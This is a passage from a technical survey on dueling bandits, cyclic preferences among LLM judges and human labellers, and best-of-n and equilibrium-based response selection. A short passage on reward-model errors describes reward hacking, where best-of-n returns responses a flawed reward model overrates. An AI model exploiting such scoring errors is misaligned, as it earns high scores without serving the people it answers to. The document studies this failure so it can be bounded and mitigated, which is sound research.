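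The guarantee holds on average over contexts. If the set contains every possible policy, the winner also has at least an even chance against any alternative in each context that can occur. Otherwise, a policy could do better in the contexts where the winner is weak, match the winner's choice probabilities in the rest, and so beat the winner on average. With a restricted set, the winner may lose badly in some contexts and make up for it in others.

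Regret here measures how far the best single policy would have beaten the arms that the learner played. If it grows more slowly than T, no policy in the set can keep beating the learner by a fixed margin. Dudík and colleagues give three algorithms:

- **SparringEXP4.P** runs two copies of Exp4.P, an adversarial bandit algorithm for policies, against each other. It works even if an adversary chooses the contexts and matrices, but it has to store a weight for every policy.
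- **SparringFPL** first collects data from duels between random pairs of arms. It then simulates a game on these data between two copies of a method that picks the policy with the best record so far, after adding some random noise to the record.
- **ProjectedGD** uses the same kind of data. It repeatedly finds the policy that does best against the current mixture, and adjusts the mixture slightly to do better against it.

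SparringFPL and ProjectedGD call an oracle instead of listing the policies. The oracle is a procedure that takes the loss of each arm in each recorded context and returns the policy with the lowest total loss. An ordinary classification algorithm can approximate it. In the table, L is ln(N/δ), where N is the number of policies and δ is the tolerated chance of error. The table omits constants.

| Algorithm | Regret | Computation |
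|---|---|---|
| SparringEXP4.P | √(KTL) | time and memory proportional to the number of policies |
| SparringFPL | K^(2/3) T^(2/3) L^(1/3) | K^(10/3) T^(4/3) / L^(1/3) oracle calls |
| ProjectedGD | K^(2/3) T^(2/3) L^(1/3) | K^(16/3) T^(4/3) / L^(4/3) oracle calls |

With ten arms, a million rounds, 2^100 policies and δ = 0.05, the regret formulas give about 27,000 for SparringEXP4.P and 190,000 for SparringFPL and ProjectedGD. But SparringEXP4.P would have to store 2^100 weights, which is impossible. The other two instead call an oracle that solves a classification problem each time, and their formulas give about 50 billion calls for SparringFPL and 70 billion for ProjectedGD. These oracle methods are efficient in theory, since the computation they need barely depends on the number of policies, but at this scale the bounds don't guarantee that either is practical. Dudík and colleagues point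 out that the oracle methods' fixed exploration phase does have a practical advantage, because many large systems can log random comparisons but cannot update their choices after each one.

### When few arms matter

A regret of √(KT) grows with the total number of arms, K, although the winning lottery may use only a few. *Instance-dependent Regret Bounds for Dueling Bandits* (Balsubramani, Karnin and colleagues, 2016) replaces K with s, the number of arms in the winner's support, meaning those with positive weight. If the von Neumann winner is unique, the regret is at most of order √(sT), plus a constant that depends on the matrix but not on T.

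Replacing K with s divides the leading term by almost seven when there are 136 rankers and the support contains three, a common size in the web-search data described earlier. The gain may be small in a short run, because the constant can be large when some arms outside the support are nearly good enough to belong to it.

Ito and colleagues get a similar bound from plain sparring with Tsallis-INF, without assuming a unique winner. For a dueling bandit, it is of the order

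√((s − 1) · T) + log T × sum of 1 / Δ(i) over all arms i outside the support

where s is now the largest support of any von Neumann winner, and Δ(i) is the margin by which arm i loses to the winning lottery. If there is a Condorcet winner, s is one and the first term disappears. What remains is the log T regret of the specialized Condorcet algorithms. The same pair of learners therefore adapts to both cases, and nobody has to know in advance whether the preferences contain a cycle.

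A second bound depends on how evenly the lottery spreads its weight. Its √T term is roughly proportional to the sum of the square roots of the weights, minus one. That quantity is 0.73 for an even split among three arms and 0.63 for the three-response cycle, but only 0.19 if one arm has 98 percent of the weight and two others have 1 percent each. A nearly pure lottery can therefore be easier to learn than one would expect from the number of arms it uses. But the bound also has a log T term that can become very large when some quite different mixture is almost as good as the winner.

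The choice of bandit algorithm matters more here than one might expect from the experiments of Ailon and colleagues. Ito and colleagues tested three algorithms on a game with two options per player and a mixed equilibrium, which they made harder to learn as the number of rounds, T, grew. Regret grew at about T^(1/3) for Tsallis-INF and √T for Exp3, a standard adversarial algorithm. For UCB1, an optimistic algorithm designed for fixed payoffs, it grew roughly in proportion to T. The game was not symmetric, so it was not a dueling bandit, but the result shows that two algorithms that each work well on fixed payoffs can fail when they play each other.

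*Thompson Sampling for Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2026) finds the same division between pure and mixed equilibria for a method based on random draws. The method's total distance from equilibrium over T rounds grows at most as √T when the equilibrium is unique, and at most as log T when it is also pure. In *Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback*, Yılmaz and Dimitrakakis (2025) let a single learner control both players and eliminate pairs of options, as a dueling bandit learner could. Their regret bound also grows as log T, but their method searches only for pure equilibria, so it cannot handle cycles.

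### Identifying the winner from noisy duels

If only the final choice matters, a learner can duel every pair equally often, estimate the matrix and solve the linear program. If every estimated entry is within ε of the truth, no arm beats the resulting lottery with probability above 1/2 + ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, for ε = 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of error, about 960 duels per pair are enough for three arms, or 2,900 in all. Sixteen arms need about 1,700 for each of the 120 pairs by the same calculation, or just over 200,000.

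Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff (2023), in *Instance-dependent Sample Complexity Bounds for Zero-sum Matrix Games*, prove a general result of this kind, in which the number of samples per entry grows as log(K/δ)/ε². They also show that the 1/ε² factor is unavoidable in the worst case. Sparring scales better with the number of arms because it doesn't have to measure duels between arms that both sides have mostly stopped choosing. It needs on the order of K/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

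To identify a Condorcet winner, a learner only needs to establish whether it beats every other response with probability above one half, and more precision is useless after that. The weights of a von Neumann winner's lottery, however, depend on the exact margins. In a cycle of three, each response's weight is proportional to the margin in the duel between the other two. If B beat C with probability 0.62 instead of 0.60, A's weight would rise from 16.7 to 19.4 percent, even though A's own win probabilities had not changed. A learner can therefore only approximate a mixed winner, and more duels always help.

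*Near-Optimal Pure Exploration in Matrix Games* (Maiti, Boczar and colleagues, 2023) treats the Condorcet winner as a pure-strategy equilibrium. Its algorithm repeatedly looks for an opponent that beats most of the remaining arms, tests every remaining arm against that opponent and drops the worse half. The number of duels it needs follows the formula given earlier for the winner's row of the matrix. If one of sixteen arms beats all the others with probability 0.6, the formula gives about 4,500 duels for a 5 percent chance of error, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. Estimating the whole matrix to within 0.05 takes 200,000 duels, and even then the lottery could have half its weight on the other fifteen arms and still meet the tolerance.

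Approximate answers can be even worse in the four-response example. A is the von Neumann winner, but B loses to it only 55 percent of the time and beats the other two easily, so a lottery that always returns B meets a tolerance of 0.05. To rule out that lottery, a learner has to set ε below A's margin over B, which is unknown at the start.

Some games with mixed equilibria need far fewer samples than the worst case. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff characterize these savings when one player has only two options, and leave the general case to future work. Their results do not cover cyclic preferences, because a cycle needs at least three arms and a symmetric game with two options per player always has a pure equilibrium.

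### What the guarantee covers

Averaged over the lottery's draws, no fixed rival wins more than half the time, but a single draw can lose badly. In the three-response cycle, the lottery returns B one time in six, and B loses to A 90 percent of the time.

The guarantee also requires the rival to commit before the draw. A rival that saw the draw first could answer A with C, B with A and C with B. It would win

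1/6 × 0.6 + 1/6 × 0.9 + 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.65

of its duels. Someone who receives one response and can compare it with the alternatives is in this position.

Changing the exact winner slightly can remove the worst draws. If the lottery gives B's share to C, it returns A one time in six and C the rest of the time. Its strongest rivals, B and C, then win 51.7 percent of their duels against it instead of 50, but neither A nor C loses to any other response more than 60 percent of the time.

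## How often language-model preferences are cyclic

The four definitions can pick different responses when preferences form a cycle, or when the margins are as uneven as in the four-response example. A group's majority preferences can form a cycle even if each member ranks the responses consistently. A cycle can also come from a single judge whose choices contradict each other.

### Consistent people, cyclic majorities

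Suppose three people rank three responses:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A | B | C |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | C | A | B |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each majority is two to one, so the preference matrix has a cycle in which every win has probability 2/3. This is the Condorcet paradox. All three responses tie on Copeland and Borda scores, and the von Neumann winner assigns each a probability of 1/3. Asking the same people again would not remove the cycle, because it does not come from mistakes in their answers.

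One judge can also produce a cycle by weighing several criteria. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge who compares answers on rigour, richness and vividness, and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. If rigour ranks the answers A, B, C, richness ranks them B, C, A, and vividness ranks them C, A, B, the judge's preferences form the same cycle as those of the three people in the table. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) likewise represents a language model's choices as a mixture of several consistent orderings. Judges can also contradict themselves for other reasons, such as being unable to tell two similar answers apart.

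### Cycles under random rankings

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, calculate how likely cycles are when a panel of labellers ranks n responses. In their simplest model, every labeller picks a ranking at random, with all orders equally likely. For any panel of at least three, the chance of a cycle somewhere is then at least

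1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The chance of having no cycle therefore shrinks exponentially as the number of responses grows.

The proof is simplest for three labellers:

1. Divide the responses into triples that have no response in common.
2. Each labeller can order a triple in six ways, so the panel can order it in 6³ = 216 ways. The majorities form a cycle only if the labellers hold the three rankings in the table above, in any order, or the reverse of those three. That makes 12 cases, and 12/216 = 1/18.
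3. Under random rankings, the order within one triple is independent of the order within another. The chance that none of the triples is cyclic is (17/18)^⌊n/3⌋, where ⌊n/3⌋ is the number of triples.

With 64 responses there are 21 such triples, so the chance of a cycle is at least 70 percent. With 300 responses it is at least 99.7 percent. The true chances are higher because other triples, which are not included in the proof, can also form cycles.

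Real labellers agree with each other more than random rankings do, so Liu and colleagues extend the theorem to the Luce model. In this model, each response has a weight, and a labeller ranks the responses from the top down, picking each one with probability proportional to its weight. The result is still exponential if the weights stay within fixed bounds, but its constants can be too weak to be useful. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the proof guarantees only about a one in 216 million chance that three labellers' majority preferences form a cycle on a given triple of responses, which is too small to give a reason to expect a cycle among 64 responses.

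The cycles in the Luce model also arise because the panel is small. The model's pairwise probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the population the labellers come from has no cycle. If the weights all differ, a large enough panel would almost certainly recover their order.

### Cycles that leave a winner

A pool of responses can contain a cycle and still have a Condorcet winner. In an example from Liu and colleagues, one response beats three others with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, and those three form a cycle. Because of the cycle, no set of scores can reproduce all the majorities, but the best response is still clear.

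Under random rankings, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls far more slowly than the chance of having no cycle as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labellers, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls roughly as 1/√n, so halving it takes about four times as many responses. Direct calculation gives 73 percent with 8 responses and 32 percent with 64. Kim and Shin (2026), in *Kelly's conjectures on Condorcet winner probabilities for odd electorates*, prove that each added response lowers the chance when the number of labellers is odd and at least three. Adding two labellers also lowers it if there are at least three responses. With three responses, the chance falls from 94.4 percent with three labellers to about 91.2 percent with a very large number of labellers.

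When there is no Condorcet winner, the size of the top cycle shows how many responses share the top. The top cycle, also called the Smith set, is the smallest set whose members all beat every response outside it. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, a von Neumann winner gives weight only to members of this set, and some training objectives are designed to produce the same property. The Borda winner can lie outside the set, as B does in the four-response example.

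In *On the Cardinality of the Smith Set under Impartial Culture*, Berchenko and Liu (2026) find that if a fixed odd number of voters rank alternatives at random, the chance that the Smith set contains every alternative approaches one as the number of alternatives, n, grows. Small Smith sets become unlikely because each member has to beat every alternative outside the set. With three voters, the chance of a Smith set of one, meaning a Condorcet winner, falls as n^(−1/2), and the chance of a set of three falls as n^(−3/2). Going from 16 to 64 responses would therefore roughly halve the chance of a Condorcet winner and divide the chance of a three-member set by about eight. If rankings were random, narrowing a large pool of responses to its Smith set would usually remove nothing.

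Real elections have a Condorcet winner much more often than random rankings do. *BallotRank* (2026) reports one in 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections, or 98.7 percent. This figure does not directly apply to language models, because those elections have many voters and few candidates, whereas a model can produce hundreds of responses for a handful of labellers.

### Inconsistent model judges

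Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often language-model judges contradict themselves. They took the answers of three models to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a set of varied open-ended tasks, and had a judge compare every pair. They used two measures:

- **The share of non-transitive cases** is the percentage of instructions on which the three verdicts contradict each other, for example by forming a cycle.
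- **Soft deviation** also uses the judge's stated probabilities. It predicts each pair's win rate from the other two pairs with the Bradley–Terry model, then averages the distances between predicted and observed rates, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

The soft measure distinguishes small violations of transitivity from large ones. Suppose a judge is certain that A beats B and that B beats C. A 0.49 probability that A beats C and a probability of zero both count as non-transitive, but zero is much further from what the other two verdicts imply.

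| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo: cases | GPT-4-Turbo: deviation | GPT-3.5-Turbo: cases | GPT-3.5-Turbo: deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well above B, B well above C | 3.98% | 0.1121 | 21.37% | 0.2654 |
| A well above B, B close to C | 5.96% | 0.1336 | 22.48% | 0.2586 |
| A close to B, B well above C | 3.98% | 0.1215 | 22.86% | 0.2625 |
| All three close | 8.45% | 0.1431 | 20.87% | 0.2629 |

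The stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo, produced cycles about twice as often when all three models were close in quality as when they were far apart. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was high in every case, not much below the 25 percent expected from tossing a coin for each pair, since two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Several samples from one base policy are probably closer in quality than answers from three different models, which would make cycles more likely in best-of-n.

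Both judges are now old, and newer ones have not always been more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7 percent for GPT-4o, 12.2 percent for Llama-4 and 15.3 percent for Gemini-2.5 on long answers to questions. These models are no longer current either, and their rates are hard to compare with those in the table because the test was different.

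*JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports a much lower rate for JEV, a model that it compares with language models on political science tasks. When JEV compared every pair among 80 responses, 639 of the 82,160 triples (0.8 percent) were cyclic. The paper also reports that JEV scored 0.97 on Kendall's coefficient of consistence, which is one when no triples are cyclic and zero when as many as possible are. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) traces this classical test of judges to Kendall and Smith.

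Yu and colleagues report a much higher figure, 67.96 percent for Qwen2.5-Max, but it measures something else. They had the judge compare seven models' answers to each question and counted a tie whenever reversing the order of two answers changed the verdict. They then looked for groups in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every answer to every other. The figure is the share of answers in such groups, excluding groups of two and groups made up entirely of ties.

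This measure can be high even for a sensible judge. Suppose the judge calls a tie between each pair of neighbours in a ranking of seven answers but gets every other pair right. The ties link all seven answers into one group, so the measure is 100 percent, although no decisive verdict contradicts the ranking.

Yu and colleagues also trained smaller judges on Qwen2.5-Max's verdicts after removing the roughly one-fifth that conflicted with a consistent order. Compared with training on all the verdicts, this lowered their measure of inconsistency from 64.28 to 50.50 percent on average, but raised agreement with human annotators only from 66.5 to 67.1 percent. A judge that always chose the longer answer, for example, would never produce a cycle but could still choose the worse answer.

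### Position bias

Some contradictions come from position bias, a tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if A appears before B, B before C and C before A, whatever the responses contain.

The usual remedy is to ask about each pair in both orders and average the results. Xu and colleagues did this for the figures in the table above, asking twice in each order. Compared with picking an order at random, using both orders reduced non-transitivity by 17 to 44 percent for GPT-4-Turbo but slightly increased it for GPT-3.5-Turbo. On more than 96 percent of instructions, GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict on at least one of the three pairs changed with the order, and averaging left many of its preferences close to 0.5.

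Position bias does not fully explain the non-transitivity, because GPT-4-Turbo still produced some non-transitive verdicts on instructions where swapping the order of the outputs never changed its verdict on a pair. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt helped slightly. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made non-transitive verdicts more common. Allowing ties worsened both position bias and non-transitivity.

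Asking in both orders doubles the number of calls to the judge, but not every pair needs it. *JEV versus LLMs* gives the share of 27,367 pairs on which JEV's choice changed with the order:

| Probability JEV gave its choice | Pairs | Choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5,537 | 36.55% |
| 0.50–0.70 | 2,984 | 11.46% |
| 0.70–0.85 | 2,881 | 1.39% |
| 0.85–0.95 | 3,862 | 0.03% |
| Above 0.95 | 12,103 | 0.00% |

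Repeating only the comparisons where the judge's confidence was below 0.85, which were 42 percent of the total, would have caught nearly every change. This works only if confidence predicts stability well, which users would have to check for each judge.

### Evidence from human votes

Two 2026 studies test whether human preferences are cyclic, using votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds up the log-odds of winning around each loop of models. Bradley–Terry gives each model a single score and treats the log-odds as the difference between two scores, so the total around any loop must be zero. The totals from the votes differ from zero by more than sampling noise explains, but the effect is small. A single-score model loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison.

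The total can be nonzero without a majority cycle. In the four-response example, going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.20 + 2.20 − 0.20 = 2.20, even though A beats both B and C. Xing shows how uneven attention could cause this. If people notice the difference between B and C more easily than the difference between A and C, the majority can favour the better item in every pair while a fitted Bradley–Terry model still ranks B above A.

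*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) reports another departure from Bradley–Terry in 1.8 million votes. Votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry predicts, perhaps because people judge near-copies on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard's order.

Both studies compare whole models and combine votes from many prompts and people, which can hide cycles. Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models after averaging GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all instructions, despite the contradictions on individual instructions. There appears to be no 2026 measurement of how often majority human preferences form cycles among several responses to the same prompt. Jahan and colleagues' dataset contains 1.3 million human preferences, but the cycle rates they report are for model judges.

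### From triples to pools

Many pools may lack a Condorcet winner even when the rate of cyclic triples is low. A pool of eight responses contains 56 triples, so a rate of 4 percent means an average of 2.24 cyclic triples per pool. If the triples were independent, 90 percent of pools would contain at least one cyclic triple. But each pair of responses belongs to six triples, so one surprising verdict can make several of them cyclic.

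Whether a pool has a Condorcet winner also depends on where the cycles are. Suppose eight responses are ranked so that each beats all those below it. Reversing only the result between the first and third creates a single cyclic triple but leaves no Condorcet winner, because the first now loses to the third, the second to the first and the third to the second. If instead one response beats the other seven, and those seven form as many cyclic triples as possible among themselves, the pool has 14 cyclic triples, a quarter of all its triples, and still has a Condorcet winner.

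An average of 4 percent cyclic triples is therefore compatible with every pool having a Condorcet winner, or with none having one. The random-ranking model falls between these extremes, since with three labellers 5.6 percent of triples are cyclic and 27 percent of pools of eight have no Condorcet winner. To find the share of pools without a winner for a real judge, one has to compare the responses in each pool and check whether one beats all the others.

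A pool with no cycles can still have different Condorcet and Borda winners if strong transitivity fails. *JEV versus LLMs* tested weak and strong transitivity on 11,841 ordered triples. Weak transitivity, which concerns only the direction of each preference, held in 98.37 percent of them, and strong transitivity held in 80.21 percent. Not every failure makes the two winners differ, but for this judge uneven margins were a much more common possible cause of disagreement than cycles.

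## Best-of-n when every pair is compared

In this setting, a system samples n responses to a prompt and a judge compares every pair. With 64 responses there are 2,016 pairs, which require 4,032 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders. The system only has to decide which response to return, since it doesn't need to choose which duels to hold. The table shows four rules for choosing a response and what each rule returns for the two running examples.

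| Rule | What it returns | Four-response example | Three-response cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | the response that a reward model scores highest | depends on the reward model | depends on the reward model |
| Borda | the response with the highest average chance of winning | B | A |
| Copeland | the response that beats the most others | A | three-way tie |
| Equilibrium lottery | a random draw from the von Neumann winner, which a linear program computes | A | C two times in three, A or B otherwise |

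### What the Borda score measures

The Borda score gives every opponent equal weight, which is an arbitrary choice in many problems. In best-of-n, the opponents are independent draws from the base policy, so the score estimates how often a response would beat another response from the same model. For any given response, the estimate is unbiased, and with 63 opponents its standard error is at most 0.5/√63, or about 6 percentage points.

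The five copies of C that made B the Borda winner of the three-response cycle therefore reflect the base policy accurately if it produces C five times as often as A or B. A fresh answer will then be C five times in seven, and B will beat a fresh answer 51.4 percent of the time, compared with 48.6 percent for A.

The interpretation holds only if the pool is a plain sample from one model. If the system removes duplicates, combines several models or asks a model to improve its earlier answers, the Borda score measures the win rate against the resulting pool instead.

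### The best of n against a fresh draw

Suppose there is a perfect ranking of the responses, with no ties, and the better response always wins. Now draw one more response from the base policy. All n + 1 responses are equally likely to be the best, so the new one is best with probability 1/(n + 1). The best of the original n therefore beats a fresh draw with probability

n / (n + 1)

This is 80 percent for 4 responses, 94.1 percent for 16 and 98.5 percent for 64. Doubling the pool from 64 to 128 adds less than one percentage point.

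Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is an upper limit on the win rate. Ties can keep the win rate well below it. In one of their examples, a model gives only two answers, equally often, and one is better. If a tie counts as half a win, the best answer from even a very large pool wins only 75 percent of the time, because half of fresh draws are also the better answer and tie with it. Uncertain preferences also lower the limit. If the better response wins 90 percent of duels, the best of 64 beats a fresh draw about 89 percent of the time.

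The formula also shows that the winner's Borda score overstates how often it would beat a fresh draw. With a perfect ranking, the best of four responses beats the other three and scores 1, but on average it beats only 80 percent of fresh draws. The highest of several estimates usually overstates the true value, and here the difference shrinks as n grows.

### When the reward model makes mistakes

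Best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely as under the base policy. If a reward model badly overrates one response in a thousand, best-of-64 could return such a response more than 6 percent of the time. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores by exploiting errors in the reward model.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much true reward is lost this way. They compare best-of-n with some better policy, using two quantities:

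- The error ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on responses from the base policy.
- The coverage coefficient C is the average, over responses from the better policy, of how many times likelier that policy makes them than the base policy does. If the better policy picks evenly from the base policy's top 1 percent, C is 100.

For rewards between 0 and 1, leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss from best-of-n is at most

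C/n + ε√n

The first term falls with n because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response, while the second grows because the pool is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model overrates. With C = 27 and ε = 0.001, the two terms are equal at n = 900 and add up to 0.06. At n = 10,000, the second term alone is 0.1.

Even with the best n, the loss can be as large as ε^(2/3). No method can guarantee a loss below about ε√C, or 0.005 in this example. Best-of-n matches that bound only under a stricter condition, which limits how much likelier the better policy makes every response, not just the average one.

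Huang and colleagues reach the optimal rate with the algorithm InferenceTimePessimism. It returns only responses that score above a cut-off, and weights each one in proportion to how far it exceeds the cut-off. The top-scoring response is therefore favoured but not certain to be returned, which limits the harm from one large scoring error. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new algorithm's accuracy did not fall in the same way.

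The result changes if the goal is a high win rate against the base policy, which is what Borda estimates. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by how often it puts two base-policy responses in the wrong order. They prove that plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n is then optimal up to a logarithmic factor, and that the algorithm of Huang and colleagues can do much worse. The worst cases for expected reward rely on rare responses with very large rewards, which matter less for the win rate because a win counts the same however large the difference in reward.

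A pool that is too large can still do harm, so Sriraman and Block suggest returning a random response from the top fraction of the pool. With a perfect ranking, a random pick from the top 4 of 64 responses beats a fresh draw 96.2 percent of the time, compared with 98.5 percent for the top response. But the guarantee no longer gets worse as the pool grows if the fraction stays fixed. The analysis assumes that every response has a true reward, so it doesn't cover cycles.

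### Best-of-Nash and Nash Mirror Descent

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) drop that assumption and aim for the equilibrium lottery. Their first algorithm, Best-of-Nash, samples n responses, compares every pair with a preference model, solves the linear program and returns a response drawn from the resulting lottery.

The second algorithm, Nash Mirror Descent, avoids the linear program, whose running time grows as n^3.5. It starts with equal weights on all responses and repeats three steps:

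1. Compute each response's chance of beating a draw from the current lottery.
2. Multiply each response's running weight by e^(chance/β), where β controls the size of the step, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
3. Apply the same multiplication again to get the next lottery, on the guess that the next round will be much like this one. The running weights keep only the first multiplication.

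The final lottery is the average of the lotteries from all rounds. In the first round the current lottery is uniform, so the chances in step 1 are Borda scores, except that each response also faces itself. In the three-response cycle, these chances are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C. With β = 2, A's weight in the lottery rises from 33.3 to 36.7 percent. Over many rounds the average approaches the von Neumann winner, as it does in sparring. For 64 responses, 882 rounds are enough to guarantee that no response in the pool beats the lottery more than 51 percent of the time, according to the preference model.

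Hosseini and colleagues measure failure by the duality gap, which here is twice the strongest rival's win rate minus one. A gap of 0.1 means that some response beats the lottery 55 percent of the time. The rival can be any response the model could give, whether or not it is in the pool. For Best-of-Nash,

duality gap ≤ 3 · ε · C_uni, provided that n ≥ 4 · ln(2/ε) · C_uni

The constant is 5 instead of 3 for Nash Mirror Descent. ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error over pairs from the base policy. C_uni is the largest coverage coefficient any policy can have, which equals one divided by the probability of the model's least likely response.

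The proof has two parts. First, under the preference model's estimates, no response in the pool beats the lottery more than half the time, so a rival in the pool can do so only if those estimates are wrong. Second, if n is large enough, the strongest rival is very probably in the pool.

### Why the bound can't be much better

A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve on ε · C_uni by more than a constant factor. Suppose there are K equally likely responses. According to the preference model, the first beats all the others by a small gap δ, and the others tie. Two true matrices are equally compatible with these figures:

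- The first response really beats the second by 3δ.
- The second response really beats the first by δ.

In both cases the preference model is wrong by 2δ about a single pair, so an algorithm that uses only the model's estimates can't distinguish the cases. Giving the first response all the weight is right in one case and wrong in the other. The safest choice is to give it half the weight, which still leaves a gap of at least δ. With 64 responses and δ = 0.05, the model's root-mean-square error is only about 0.002, because the error affects only one of the 2,016 pairs.

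The table compares this result with the earlier ones, leaving out constants.

| Goal | Error measure | Best possible guarantee | Method that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High expected reward | error in the reward | ε√C | InferenceTimePessimism |
| High win rate against the base policy | share of pairs in the wrong order | smallest value over M of Mε + the better policy's excess over M times the base policy | tuned best-of-n, up to a logarithmic factor |
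| No strong rival | error in the win probability | ε · C_uni | Best-of-Nash, Nash Mirror Descent |

Hosseini and colleagues conclude that poor coverage does more harm when preferences are general than when each response has a reward. In their proof, this is because a reward model has to be accurate about the responses that the system returns, whereas a preference model has to be accurate about both those responses and their possible rivals. Each requirement contributes a factor of up to √C_uni. However, the rates in the first and third rows are for different kinds of failure, so they do not show how much harder one problem is than the other.

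For long text, the third guarantee has little practical value. It requires n to be large enough that even the rarest response is expected to appear many times in the pool, about 21 if ε is 0.01. A pool of 64 meets that condition only if the model has at most three possible responses. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability one half, has probability 2^(−100), so the condition would require more than 10^30 samples. Any case for using Best-of-Nash with 64 responses therefore has to come from experiments.

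### Results with 64 responses

Hosseini and colleagues tested their methods on 100 prompts from each of three datasets: TLDR (summarization), HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) and UltraFeedback (instruction following). An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model generated the responses, and a preference model of the same size compared them. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then judged each response the methods returned against a reference answer from the dataset, once in each order. If the two judgments disagreed, the result was a draw, worth half a win.

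| Dataset | Base policy | Borda | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

All three rules improve on the base policy by about 10 to 25 points. Best-of-Nash is ahead of Borda by 1.0, 0.9 and 3.1 points, which is too little to establish a difference with 100 prompts. If the two rules return different responses to 26 of the prompts, and the results for those responses are independent, the standard error of the difference could be as high as 3.6 points. Averaging over repeated draws would reduce this, but not the uncertainty from using only 100 prompts. Best-of-Nash also beats Nash Mirror Descent by 0.4, 1.0 and 2.1 points, although both are meant to produce the same lottery.

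The assumption of 26 prompts comes from a diagnostic by Hosseini and colleagues. In 73.8 percent of the 64-response pools they checked, the Borda winner was also the Condorcet winner, so Copeland and the equilibrium lottery select it too. They argue that the results are similar because of this property of the data, so the similarity is not evidence that computing the equilibrium is redundant.

The argument is right, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium helps in the other pools. If the same share applies to each dataset, the whole advantage over Borda comes from about a quarter of the prompts. On those prompts, Best-of-Nash would lead Borda by about 4 points on TLDR, 3 on HelpSteer2 and 12 on UltraFeedback. These differences would matter if they were real, but each is estimated from only about 26 prompts.

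Some of the other 26.2 percent of pools may have a Condorcet winner that is not the Borda winner, as in the four-response example. In those pools, Copeland and the lottery would both pick the Condorcet winner. Only pools with no Condorcet winner require randomizing among responses, and the diagnostic does not count them. At least 73.8 percent of the pools had a Condorcet winner, far more than the 32 percent expected if three labellers ranked 64 responses at random.

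A larger experiment of the same kind would still not test the equilibrium's guarantee, because it would measure wins against one fixed answer per prompt, whereas the lottery is meant to do well against its strongest rival. Which rule looks better depends on that reference answer. In the three-response cycle, Borda returns A, which wins 90 percent of the time if the reference is B but only 40 percent if it is C. The lottery wins 50 percent of the time against either. A direct test would search a second pool for the response that most often beats each rule's choice, averaging over the lottery's draws.

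Borda estimates the win rate against the base policy, so it does not target the win rate against a fixed reference answer either. Sriraman and Block extend their guarantee to other opponents, but the reward-model error term in their bound is then multiplied by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability of giving a response to the base policy's. For a single reference answer, L is one divided by the base policy's probability of producing that exact answer, which is very large for long text.

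### Comparisons with other methods

In another experiment, Hosseini and colleagues compared Best-of-Nash with a Bradley–Terry reward model. They trained the reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting model on the same HelpSteer2 data, and sampled 128 responses per prompt. The win rate was 47.0 percent for a random response, 64.0 percent for the response with the highest reward and 68.0 percent for Best-of-Nash.

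The experiment changed both the kind of judge and the selection rule, so either or both could have caused the 4-point difference. Applying Borda to the same pairwise judgments would have separated the two effects. Borda came close to Best-of-Nash in the earlier tests, so most of any real gain may come from comparing responses directly. If this test also used 100 prompts, the difference is again within sampling error.

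Hosseini and colleagues also compared their two selection methods with training. On TLDR, both roughly matched a version of the model fine-tuned on preference data. With a much smaller model on HelpSteer2, the base policy's win rate was 34.2 percent, and one round of training towards an equilibrium raised it to about 41 percent. Best-of-Nash reached 50.5 percent and Nash Mirror Descent 52.0 percent without training, but both needed 64 samples and about 2,000 comparisons per answer. Surprisingly, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters did about as well on TLDR as the 8-billion one.

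### Round-robin voting in translation

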